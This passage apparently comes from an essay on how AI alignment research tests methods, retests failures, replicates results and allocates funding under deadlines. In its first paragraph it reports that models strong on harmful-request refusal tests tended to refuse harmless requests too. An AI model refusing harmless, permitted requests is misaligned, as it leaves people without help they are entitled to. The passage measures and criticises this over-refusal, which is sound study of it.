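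Fonseca Rivera and colleagues stress that a short test has the same limits as the long one. Reproducing a benchmark's score with ten items doesn't show that the benchmark predicts safety in real use, or that the same items will remain informative for future models. In their data, models that scored well on two leading tests of refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on a test of answering harmless ones. A lab that used the short version of either refusal test to choose a training method could save time and money but end up with a model that refuses too much.

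### Keeping rejected approaches alive

More precise tests can't help a method that nobody tests, so some remedies concern how a field divides its effort. Suppose a field reserves one project in ten for whichever of two approaches looks worse, and the true gap between them is 5 points. If the field has judged correctly, the reserve lowers the average result by half a point per project. If it has judged wrongly, it would lose 5 points on every later project without the reserve. The reserve is worthwhile if the chance of a wrong judgement is above about 10%, or somewhat more if the correction is slow. That chance is 27% after one test and one training run of each approach. After eight, it is 4%, and the field can reasonably drop the approach that looks worse.

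Retesting can also start with the most promising failures, provided that researchers publish them. In the field with 1,000 ideas, about 151 of the ideas that failed scored at least one standard error better than the old method. About 31 of those were good, or one in five, compared with one in eleven among all the failures. Retesting these 151 at 80% power would recover about 25 good ideas. It would take about one and a half times as many prompts as all 1,000 original tests, so it would be worthwhile only if the field valued those 25 ideas highly.

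In *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science*, Lewandowsky and Oberauer (2020) argue against replicating every result before publication. They simulated a community that ran 100 studies, where 9% of the possible effects were real. In one version, researchers replicated every significant result before publishing it. In the other, they published immediately, and the community replicated only the results that interested it. Both versions found about the same number of real and interesting effects, but replicating first took about 10% more experiments, and nearly 40% more when a good theory guided the research.

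Their advice suits a field where a false result does little harm before somebody checks it. In alignment research, the interesting results are also the ones people build on, so they would have to be replicated first. Neither version of the simulation retests ideas that failed, so it doesn't show whether retesting would recover good ones.

Funders can also leave part of their choice to chance. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) reports that New Zealand's Health Research Council began doing this in 2013 and the Swiss National Science Foundation in 2019, and that many agencies have followed. Typically, reviewers' scores determine each proposal's chance of winning. Funders do this partly because those scores predict a project's later success poorly. Supporters also hope that lotteries will encourage risky research and reduce the effect of reviewers' favouritism.

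Lotteries are arbitrary in their own way. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) found that under existing designs, changing one review by one point could change a proposal's chance of success by more than 0.3. It proposes a design in which the chances change more gradually. If the scores contain any information, a lottery also funds slightly worse projects on average than choosing the top scores would, but it gives the field more variety.

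That variety may not last in a field with strong camps. Suppose a lottery fills half of the posts in Akerlof and Michaillat's model and gives both camps the same chance. This halves the better camp's disadvantage, so if that camp is below the threshold, it still shrinks, but half as fast. Researchers therefore have more time to develop better tests. Reserving a minimum share of posts for small approaches would keep the camp from disappearing, but somebody would have to decide which small approaches deserve a share.

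### When a decision can't wait

Suppose a company must decide in March how to train a model that it will release widely, and the field favours the worse of two methods. The company will train the same model whether the field would discover its mistake by June (delay) or never (misdirection). If the release causes irreversible harm, delay does as much damage as misdirection. If the company can retrain the model in the summer, the two cases differ, because it will know that it should retrain only if the field has discovered the mistake.

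A deadline also changes how much testing is worthwhile. Suppose every project on a method also tests it, training runs vary as before, and a project on the worse of two methods loses 5 points. A field with 100 projects left loses least if it tries each method seven or eight times before committing, and it then commits to the worse one about 4% or 5% of the time. A field with ten projects left loses least if it tries each method once or twice, although it then commits to the worse one 19% to 27% of the time. More tests would make its choice more reliable but leave too few projects to benefit from it.

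A lab that is short of time can partly make up for it by paying for more measurements. In the two-stage example, 32 measurements in two rounds yielded a winner about 6.2 points better than average. A lab with time for only one round can get about 6.3 points by running four tests of each of the 16 methods in that round, but this takes 64 measurements, so finishing one round sooner doubles the cost.

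Nobody knows when the most important deadlines in AI will fall. If a decision has a 10% chance of becoming irreversible each year, a correction that takes one year has a 90% chance of arriving in time, one that takes five years has a 59% chance, and one that takes ten years has a 35% chance. A field that needs more than about seven years to correct a mistake would probably be too late.
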